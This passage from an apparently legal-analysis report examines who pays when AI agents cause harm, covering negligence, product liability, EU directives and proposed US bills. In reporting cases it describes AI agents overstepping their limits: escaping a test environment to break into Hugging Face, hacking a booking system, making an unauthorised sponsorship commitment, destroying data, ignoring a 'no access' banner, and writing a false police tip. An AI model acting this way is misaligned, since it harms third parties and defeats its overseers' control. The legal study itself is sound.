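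American courts also ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. According to Abungu, a claim can still fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected. A victim therefore has a better chance against the developer if the harm is described in general terms rather than in detail.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law can deal with most AI harm if courts make limited adjustments. According to Abungu, Herbosch would allow liability whenever a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. The invoice case would easily pass this test. For the break-in by Alice's class-booking agent, the result would depend on how the court described the harm. It could call it "unauthorised access to someone else's computer", which developers have now seen several times, or "identity theft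 caused by booking a class", which sounds absurd.

According to the taskforce's final statement, published on 7 July 2026, developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Liability would depend on what the AI could do, how autonomous it was, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself.

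Autonomy can also help a developer's defence, since an agent with more freedom can act in more ways that the developer could not foresee. The phrase "acts of the kind" limits this defence, because a developer that sells an agent to send email can foresee unwanted emails even if it cannot foresee what they will say. But "highly likely" is too optimistic for many victims, who would still have to overcome the limits on claims for financial loss.

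The taskforce describes a more lenient rule for deliberate misuse. A developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. If a customer had hidden an instruction in an email to the invoice agent, the developer would argue for this rule, and the victim would answer that the developer should have prevented a well-known attack.

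Intuition may be a poor guide to what a reasonable developer should expect. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot instinctively predict the harm AI systems do. That makes test results and incident records more important as evidence. A developer whose own tests show agents overstepping their limits can hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable, even if it did not expect the particular incident.

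An agent's maker should also expect errors that a single customer would consider freak accidents. If the chance of a serious billing error is 2% a year, one firm might use the agent for decades without seeing one, but a maker with 1,000 similar customers should expect about 20 every year.

### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer that owes a duty has to take reasonable precautions, but not every possible one. Judge Learned Hand put the American test into algebra in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge had broken loose from its pier in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that a defendant should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

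B < P × L

He found that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose an approval step in the invoice agent would cost $3,000 a year, mostly in staff time, and that without it there is a 2% chance each year of the $230,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × $230,000, or $4,600 a year. That is more than the step would cost, so leaving it out was careless. The same would be true at any probability above about 1.3%.

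This calculation assumes the approval step would prevent every such error. If tired employees approved some bad notices anyway, B should be compared only with the part of the loss the step would prevent. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Yearly chance of the error | Share of errors the step stops | Loss counted | Expected loss avoided each year | Worth $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
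| 2% | 100% | $230,000 | $4,600 | Yes |
| 2% | 100% | $200,000 (customer only) | $4,000 | Yes |
| 2% | 60% | $230,000 | $2,760 | No |
| 1% | 100% | $230,000 | $2,300 | No |

A developer can show that one precaution was not worth its cost and still be found careless for omitting a cheaper one. For example, the software could ask for approval only before sending a message that threatens legal consequences, rather than before every email. If that cost $500 a year and stopped half the errors, it would avoid an expected loss of $2,300, well above its cost.

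Real cases seldom have such exact numbers. American juries usually decide what was reasonable after hearing about the likelihood of harm, its severity and the available precautions, and English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. The formula still shows what evidence each side needs. The maker probably has the best estimate of P because it receives complaints from all its customers, so the claimant should ask for those complaints.

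Yao (2026) objects in *Acting with AI* that general foreseeability can establish a duty but cannot divide fault between the user and the developer. Yao would use the log to find where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one example, which the New York Times reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

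Yao sees the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, specifies the result and leaves the method open. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, so Yao would look first to whoever let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or confirmation. Unlike a human contractor, however, an agent cannot be sued, and moving the contractor's liability to the developer needs a separate justification. Yao's justification is that the developer controls the design.

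Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would have to ask before any high-risk action, show how certain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that is hard to alter. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties or have legal consequences. A notice of default would qualify because it at least affects a third party and has legal consequences. Some coding agents already ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, so a developer could hardly claim that such a step is impossible. But those checks mostly concern technical risks, and it may be harder to design software that detects the legal consequences of a politely worded paragraph.

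Users can often turn approvals off. Yao would count an informed decision to do so against the user, but would not treat permission to send replies as permission to invent damaging claims about people. In the MJ Rathbun case, Yao makes the deployer's liability depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer could still bear the main liability if its software let the agent publish attacks without review.

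### Causation and damage

The claimant must then show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Lawyers call this but-for causation. If the firm's staff would have approved all 400 notices without reading them, an approval step would not have prevented the harm, and the claim against the developer fails even if leaving the step out was careless.

AI agents are unusual in that investigators can sometimes test whether a safeguard would have prevented the harm by running the same task again. Suppose the agent sends false notices in 50 of 100 replays of the invoice task, but in only 15 of 100 when a check on the date of each price list is added. The check would have prevented about 35 of the 50 failures, or 70%, which is enough for a court that asks whether it would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If 30 failures remained, the figure would be 40%,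 and the claim would probably fail. The test requires the original model, instructions and documents, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

Herbosch compares this uncertainty to medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. Courts have long dealt with such cases without abandoning the causation requirement. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* discusses an English exception to that requirement, from Fairchild v. Glenhaven (2002), in connection with the taskforce's statement. The House of Lords allowed workers with asbestos-related cancer to sue careless employers who had increased their risk, though nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. Courts have kept the exception narrow, and applying it to several companies' software would be a bold step.

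Missing logs can damage either side's case. Bristows reports that the taskforce expects courts to handle gaps in the evidence as they do in other technically complex cases. Yao would go further and let a court draw conclusions against whichever company controlled the logging. That would give developers a reason to keep records that might otherwise help only their opponents.

Even a claimant who proves all this may lose because of the type of damage. The $200,000 loss is purely financial, and the customer has no contract with the maker and never relied on anything the maker said. In England and many American states, the customer's negligence claim would probably fail for those reasons. The invoice firm has a contract with the maker, but that contract may cap what the firm can recover.

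### When software is a defective product

If an AI agent counts as a product, someone it harms can bring a product liability claim and avoid some arguments about what the developer should have known. The American Law Institute's 1998 Third Restatement defines a product mainly as a physical object but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The court distinguished the app's design from the ideas its chatbot expressed. That distinction could make a product liability claim harder for someone whose only complaint is that an agent wrote something false.

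In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, but it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied on its own. Whittaker reports that the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, is to review the question.

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unsafe, even when the manufacturer built it as planned. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains that the Third Restatement moved these claims towards a comparison of risks and benefits, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The claimant generally has to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. For the invoice agent, that design could require approval before the agent sends a legal notice. The claimant would use the same evidence of its cost and effectiveness as under the Hand formula.

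A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly fitted wheel, and the manufacturer is liable even if it took every care. Herbosch would put inadequate training data in this category. The customer would then not have to propose a better design. But every copy of a released model has the same training, so the flaw would be in all of them rather than in a single unit. A court would have to decide what the intended design was, and a developer could argue that it released exactly the model it intended.

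A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a foreseeable danger. The invoice firm would learn little from a warning that "the agent may make mistakes", but it could act on a warning that "the agent may send formal legal notices unless you switch on approval". The firm's customers wouldn't see either warning. Yao notes that in prescription-drug cases, an adequate warning to the doctor can satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. The agent's maker could argue by analogy that it only had to warn the firm. Under the Third Restatement, however, a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design if the manufacturer could reasonably have designed the danger out.

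Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main claim against companies that develop general-purpose models. The choice between negligence and product liability matters less for purely financial loss, because in American law neither generally covers it.

### The EU's directives and the AI LEAD Act

European Union Directive 2024/2853 treats software and AI systems as products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, which date from 1985. Someone harmed by an agent sold in November 2026 may therefore have a weaker claim than someone harmed by the same agent sold in January 2027, although a substantially updated agent can count as a new product.

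Claimants must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can be liable too. The manufacturer is also responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. It can defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

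The rules on proof may matter more to people harmed by agents than the definition of a product. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. A person whose agent erased their family photographs would not have to explain how its neural network produced that action. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

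But the directive compensates only for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used professionally. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the rules as balancing the interests of consumers and producers, which helps explain why they omit most business losses. ActuIA contrasts the directive's protection for people with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear the loss when an AI agent loses money.

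False information mostly falls outside the directive as well. In the Krone case of 2021, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. It is easier to argue that an agent's design is defective than that a newspaper's text is, but the victim must still have suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers.

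The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap by helping people who sued under national fault rules. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The directive would not have created a right to compensation without fault. A French business could have used the presumption to claim lost profits, but a German business would often have gained nothing because German law would still have refused most claims for financial loss caused by carelessness. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

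Recent incidents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left, and the introduction raises the question of harm that agents do during testing. Directive 2024/2853 leaves a gap here because it does not make a manufacturer liable for a product it has not yet put on the market or into service. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a split among EU lawmakers in October. A Green MEP said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Existing rules already cover exploding chargers. The harder cases are those in which there is no physical damage but a business loses a contract.

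In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would face the same liability if it substantially modified the AI or intentionally misused it. The bill would also strike out contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could remove the caps in many agent contracts.

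| Measure | Status | What a claimant must show | False-information and lost-work harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2024/2853 | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Defect, damage and causal link | Damaged reputation, lost contracts, deleted business data, staff and volunteer time |
| AI Liability Directive | Proposed 2022, withdrawn 2025 | Fault, with help in proving causation | Whatever national fault law leaves out, often including purely financial loss |
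| AI LEAD Act | Proposed | Defective design, missing warning or another listed ground | Harm from an agent with no such defect, and probably volunteers' unpaid time |

The American bill appears to count financial and reputational injury as harm, so it would be the most useful of the three to the invoice firm's customer and to Shambaugh. But the summary lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue. It does not list companies, even though one of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer", so the customer might have to wait for an attorney general to act.

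### Whom people see as the cause

Ordinary people's intuitions about AI can affect the result when American juries decide breach and causation. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested those intuitions in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using five experiments with British and American adults recruited online. Participants read about Henry Brown, a fictional user of a popular AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much it deserved blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

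In the first experiment, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it decided by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal score of 80 and Brown 42. In a later version, Brown ordered the hack, and the scores were 82 for Brown and 62 for the AI. It made almost no difference whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well.

The fourth experiment, with 159 participants in the final sample, added the company that had developed the AI.

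| Party | Causation, user ordered the hack | Blame, user ordered the hack | Causation, AI chose the hack | Blame, AI chose the hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI system | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

When the AI chose the hack, the developer's causal score was slightly higher than the AI's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants whose story mentioned a developer gave Brown a lower causal score (38) than a separate group whose story did not (51), while the AI's score hardly changed. A deployer on trial therefore has a reason to draw the jury's attention to the developer.

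The developer's fault differed between the two stories. In the story where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had discovered the danger in testing and released the AI anyway. In the story where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to test it properly. Participants thought the developer that knew about the danger was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62), but they blamed both developers about equally. A developer should not expect a jury to be more lenient because it failed to test properly.

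No version of the story had a careful developer, so the high scores may reflect the carelessness in the story more than a general wish to blame developers. The ratings also aren't shares of fault, since participants scored each party separately and the totals exceed 100. Because a court cannot make the AI pay its part, one could drop the AI and turn the other two causal scores into shares. Brown would then get about 32% and the developer 68%, but that is only a rough indication. Brown did little except ask a vague question and go grocery shopping, while the invoice firm left a cancelled price list where its agent would use it.

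### Dividing the customer's loss

Suppose a court awards the customer $200,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the invoice firm and 40% to the maker of its agent. The firm's share is $120,000 and the maker's is $80,000. The maker can pay, but the firm has only $50,000 and no insurance that covers the claim.

Joint liability, which lawyers usually call joint and several liability, lets the customer demand compensation for the whole loss from either defendant, while separate liability limits what each defendant owes to its own share.

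| | Joint liability | Separate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Customer collects from the firm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Customer collects from the maker | $150,000 | $80,000 |
| Customer collects in total | $200,000 | $130,000 |
| Loss left with the customer | $0 | $70,000 |

Under joint liability, the maker must cover the $70,000 that the firm can't pay, which brings its share to 75% of the loss even though it was only 40% at fault. Under separate liability, the firm's customer bears that $70,000 despite having done nothing wrong. The case for joint liability seems stronger here, because the maker chose which firms to sell to and could have required them to carry insurance. It would be weaker if the maker were just 5% at fault and still had to pay $150,000.

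In England and Wales, defendants who caused the same damage are normally jointly liable for it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that a defendant that pays more than its share can claim a contribution from the others, including an AI developer at fault. If the customer collected all $200,000 from the maker, the maker could claim $120,000 from the firm but would recover only $50,000. The EU directive also makes manufacturers jointly liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage.

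American states differ on joint liability. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as a lost contract, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and other non-economic harm. In Texas, joint liability generally applies only to a defendant with more than half of the responsibility. The firm, at 60%, would be jointly liable there, but it has no more money to pay the customer. The maker, at 40%, would owe only its $80,000 share.

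The customer's conduct can reduce all these figures. If the customer ignored the notice for a week when a phone call could have saved the contract, an English court might reduce its damages by 10%, to $180,000. The taskforce accepts that this partial defence can apply to AI harm. Enyo Law notes that courts are less likely to use it against a non-commercial user than a commercial one.

Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be held liable in its place and later seek repayment. This rule does not cover the invoice case, where the developer is solvent and the firm that deployed the agent is short of money. The firm did not modify the agent or intentionally misuse it, so a court would dismiss the firm from the claim under the Act. The customer would then need to prove that the agent was defective, and state law would govern the firm's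 carelessness with the price list.

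## When nobody intended the harm or was careless

Most of the claims described so far require a careless decision, a broken promise or a defective product, and an agent can cause harm without any of them. Other laws, including most criminal ones, apply only to someone who acted intentionally or knew what they were doing. When an agent picks its own targets, there may be no such person. Lawmakers and academics have proposed ways to close both gaps, but the proposals differ a good deal in which victims they would help.

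### Hacking without a human hacker

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. An investigation by the research group METR, summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone.

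The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Some of its offences cover damage the intruder caused recklessly or did not intend at all, but even those require intentional unauthorised access. The Justice Department advises prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

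Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". American law generally attributes an employee's intent to the employer when the employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. But the law doesn't recognise intent in software, so an AI agent has no intent to attribute to the company.

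Lawyers disagree about whether repeated incidents change this. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Elimu Kajunju of the law firm Rimon Law thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. Companies do now know that test agents sometimes break out, but that is different from knowing that the agents are inside a particular company's servers. A railway company knows that accidents at level crossings will kill some people every year, and no prosecutor would say it intended those deaths. Kajunju's argument is a better case for recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, but the CFAA requires intentional access.

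Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only if the defendant violated it, so the same requirement blocks their claims. The statute also bars claims under it for negligent software design. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress let people sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack.

The August 2026 appeal ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity is a poor guide to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Users had told Perplexity's Comet agent to log in, so the dispute was over whose permission counted, theirs or Amazon's. Settling that question doesn't show that any person intended a break-in when an agent decides on its own to commit one.

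Smaller cases raise the same problem. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The case resembles the Alice hypothetical that IMDA's group discussed. British law would also have trouble holding such a user criminally liable. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the defendant intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. The Act accepts recklessness about some kinds of damage, but the defendant must still have known that they had no authority to act. A user who asked only for a place in a class would not have known that the agent was acting without authority.

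### Objective standards and duties for agents

In a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that because AI agents lack intentions, courts should judge them by objective standards, as the law often does with people. For example, a court may presume that someone intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or may ask only whether they behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin would apply such standards to an agent's conduct and hold the people and organisations behind it responsible. Otherwise, a company could reduce its legal duties by replacing an employee with software.

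The essay's two kinds of standard can produce opposite results, as in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anyone who writes "I recall seeing someone" without having seen anyone knows that the statement is false. If the law ascribed that knowledge to the agent and then to its deployer, the deployer would be liable however carefully it had supervised the test. If liability depended instead on whether the deployer had taken reasonable steps to keep its agent off police websites, a careful deployer would not be liable.

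Ascribed intent is also easier to justify in a civil case than in a criminal one. A company that pays compensation for a false filing loses money it might otherwise have had to spend on prevention. Imprisoning an engineer for a lie that only a model wrote would punish the engineer for a state of mind they never had.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties on AI agents without giving them any rights, and that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for want them to. They worry that an agent might otherwise act as a loyal henchman. The agent would own nothing, so the plan doesn't depend on collecting money from it, and the customers of an AI entity with no money would be no worse off than they are now.

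Such duties could also meet the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's objection to vicarious liability, which is that software cannot commit a wrong. If a statute prohibited agents from entering a computer without permission, a break-in by an agent would be a breach of duty even if no human had done anything wrong, and the legislature could then make the deployer or developer liable for it.

Prevention would still depend on training. In Anthropic's replays, even a "no access" banner did not always stop Opus 4.7. An agent would also need to recognise legal questions that lawyers find difficult. Some harmful actions are not illegal in themselves. A business that sends a mistaken demand for payment in good faith usually commits no offence, so even an agent that obeyed every criminal law could have sent the 400 notices.

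### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest public summary of their AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator, the bill's word for a deployer, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Both would face civil and criminal liability, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

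"Should have known" is a negligence standard. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) instead described Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. The difference would decide many cases, because a developer that never considered whether its agent could hack may have been careless but did not consciously run the risk, as recklessness requires. Legislatures seldom make mere carelessness a crime, though there are precedents, such as the American Clean Water Act, which makes some negligent discharges of pollution criminal offences.

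The bill would make a large difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, so the company could hardly say it had no reason to suspect they could hack. Instead of considering intent, a court would then have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards had been reasonable. A developer with good safeguards would still owe nothing.

The amended law would do little about most of the other harms discussed so far. Nobody hacked anything in the invoice case, the attack on Shambaugh or the Philadelphia filing. The PocketOS agent destroyed data, but it used a valid token, so a court might find that it stayed within its access. If an agent does hack something, the victim could recover some losses that ordinary negligence law often leaves out. The CFAA defines "loss" to include the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring data, as well as revenue lost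 because a service was interrupted. If the amended law kept that definition, a company whose staff spent a week repairing its systems could claim the cost of that work.

### When reasonable care is not enough

A negligence rule also leaves victims uncompensated when the harm happens despite reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. The invoice agent's approval step would have cost $3,000 a year and stopped only 60% of a 2% yearly risk, so it was not worth its price, and the maker was not careless to leave it out. But each year there is still a 2% chance that a customer loses $200,000, which is an expected loss of $4,000. Across 1,000 similar firms that comes to about 20 ruined contracts and $4 million a year, and if the maker took every worthwhile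 precaution, none of those customers has a negligence claim against it.

Strict liability would make the maker pay the $4 million. It would not make the maker add the approval step, which would save only $2,400 of expected compensation per firm. But it would change the price. If the maker charged each firm another $4,000 a year, a firm that gained $10,000 a year from the agent would keep it, and one that gained $1,500 would cancel. The second firm's agent had been doing more harm to other people than good to the firm. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1980 that a negligence rule can induce people to take proper care but does not discourage them from doing something risky too often, as long as they do it carefully.

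Strict liability also gives the maker a reason to look for better precautions. In a negligence case, the court compares the maker's conduct with the precautions the claimant can identify, and an outsider may not know that a $1,000 check on the dates of price lists would have worked as well as the $3,000 step. A maker that pays for every false notice would save money by finding the $1,000 check.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Third Restatement, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. A court might one day put the testing of agents with advanced hacking skills in that category. An agent that chases unpaid invoices meets neither condition, since it poses no physical danger and office software is in common use. Ryan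 Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

Courts can still make fault easier to prove. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues in the same report that when an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. A similar inference would help a customer who received a plainly false notice of default. But the maker could rebut it with evidence of its precautions, so the inference helps only when the customer's problem is a lack of evidence.

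### Who would impose strict liability, and for what

Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston has made one of the most developed cases for extending AI companies' liability. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would make these companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and that legislatures step in if courts refuse. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, supports strict liability on grounds of fairness, because it would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to make fortunes from AI.

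Other supporters of strict liability would limit it to the worst harm. Ohm recommended it for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI leads to death or serious physical injury. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that would impose it on developers of the most powerful systems when their products cause catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is held by a few laboratories. That argument applies just as well to a lost contract, but neither proposal would compensate the customer who lost one.

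The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) appears broader. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the draft as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue, which is what the invoice firm's customer needs. The table compares it with the Hawley–Murphy bill.

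| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deployer knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, or developer lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known the agent could hack | An agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| Defendants | Deployers and developers | Developers |
| Remedies | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Damages for the people harmed |
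| False information | No | Possibly, depending on the definition of harm |
| Disrupted work | Only if hacking caused it | Possibly, depending on the definition of harm |
| Status | Proposed, announced 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |

Reports conflict on whether the Senate bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to do so. Trahan's draft is at an earlier stage, since members of Congress use discussion drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill.

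For people harmed by false information or lost work, the definition of harm matters more than the standard of fault. If the CLAIM Act ends up covering only injury and physical damage, the customer loses, as under the Third Restatement. If it covers all financial loss, one error could expose a developer to claims from thousands of businesses, the danger that led courts to restrict such claims. The European Parliament sought a compromise in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage or certain other significant harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The EU never enacted the plan, but a cap of this kind would have allowed recovery of the whole $200,000 loss while limiting the operator's exposure.

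### Punitive damages when most harm goes untraced

Strict liability makes a company bear the cost of the harm its agents do only if victims can find the company. Suppose they manage it once in every four cases. A company that pays $200,000 each time it is caught pays $50,000 on average for each $200,000 of harm, so three-quarters of the cost stays with other people. For the average payment to equal the harm, the award A must satisfy

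1/4 × A = $200,000

which gives $800,000. Of this, $200,000 compensates the victim. The other $600,000 is punitive damages, meaning money awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the general rule in 1998: divide the harm by the probability that the defendant will have to pay.

| Share of cases traced | Award needed for a $200,000 loss | Punitive part | Punitive part divided by compensation |
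|---|---|---|---|
| All | $200,000 | $0 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | $400,000 | $200,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | $800,000 | $600,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 20 | $4,000,000 | $3,800,000 | 19 |

The US Supreme Court held in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. That would allow the award when victims trace one case in four, but probably not when they trace one in twenty. The more basic obstacle is that American states generally allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct. A company that took reasonable care has not acted that way, so a legislature would have to change the rule. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow categories of cases.

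A jury would also have to estimate how many cases nobody traced, with little evidence to go on. The invoice firm's customers knew at once who had sent the notices, so no multiplier is justified there, but an anonymous agent that publishes falsehoods is much harder to trace. If better logs and signed permissions raised the share of cases traced from one in four to one in two, the right award would fall from $800,000 to $400,000, which gives honest companies a reason to support these measures.

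In a 2024 paper, Weil proposes using punitive damages for a different purpose. Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards is too weak a deterrent. Weil would add the expected cost of such a disaster to the award in a smaller case that revealed the same danger, even if no person had been malicious or reckless. For example, suppose an agent's break-in does $200,000 of damage, and a court finds that the same fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The company would pay the $200,000 plus $10 million, the expected cost of the larger harm. But experts could easily disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred, which could put the added payment anywhere from $1 million to $100 million.

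### Insurance and empty pockets

None of these awards helps a victim if the defendant has no money. A deployer with $50,000 can pay only $50,000, whether the judgment is for $200,000 or $800,000. If victims trace one case in four, such a deployer expects to pay $12,500 for each $200,000 of harm, and a larger award would not increase that amount.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. Most countries require it of drivers, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires it of American nuclear plants. That Act also makes the industry share the cost of an accident that exceeds one plant's cover. Weil suggested that AI companies should have to buy cover in proportion to the dangerous capabilities of their systems. Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer pays the person injured by a car that was driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to find out whether the sensor or the software failed. The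 insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

British motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could compensate victims of agents whose deployers nobody can find. But it would attract false claims, because anyone with a deleted file could blame an unknown agent. It would also be hard to decide who should contribute, since there is no register of agents as there is of cars.

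Insurers have been reducing their exposure. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add the data company Verisk's standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. One version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the part of a policy that covers defamation. A narrower version excludes only personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. A small firm that renews its insurance without reading the changes could deploy an agent thinking it still has cover.

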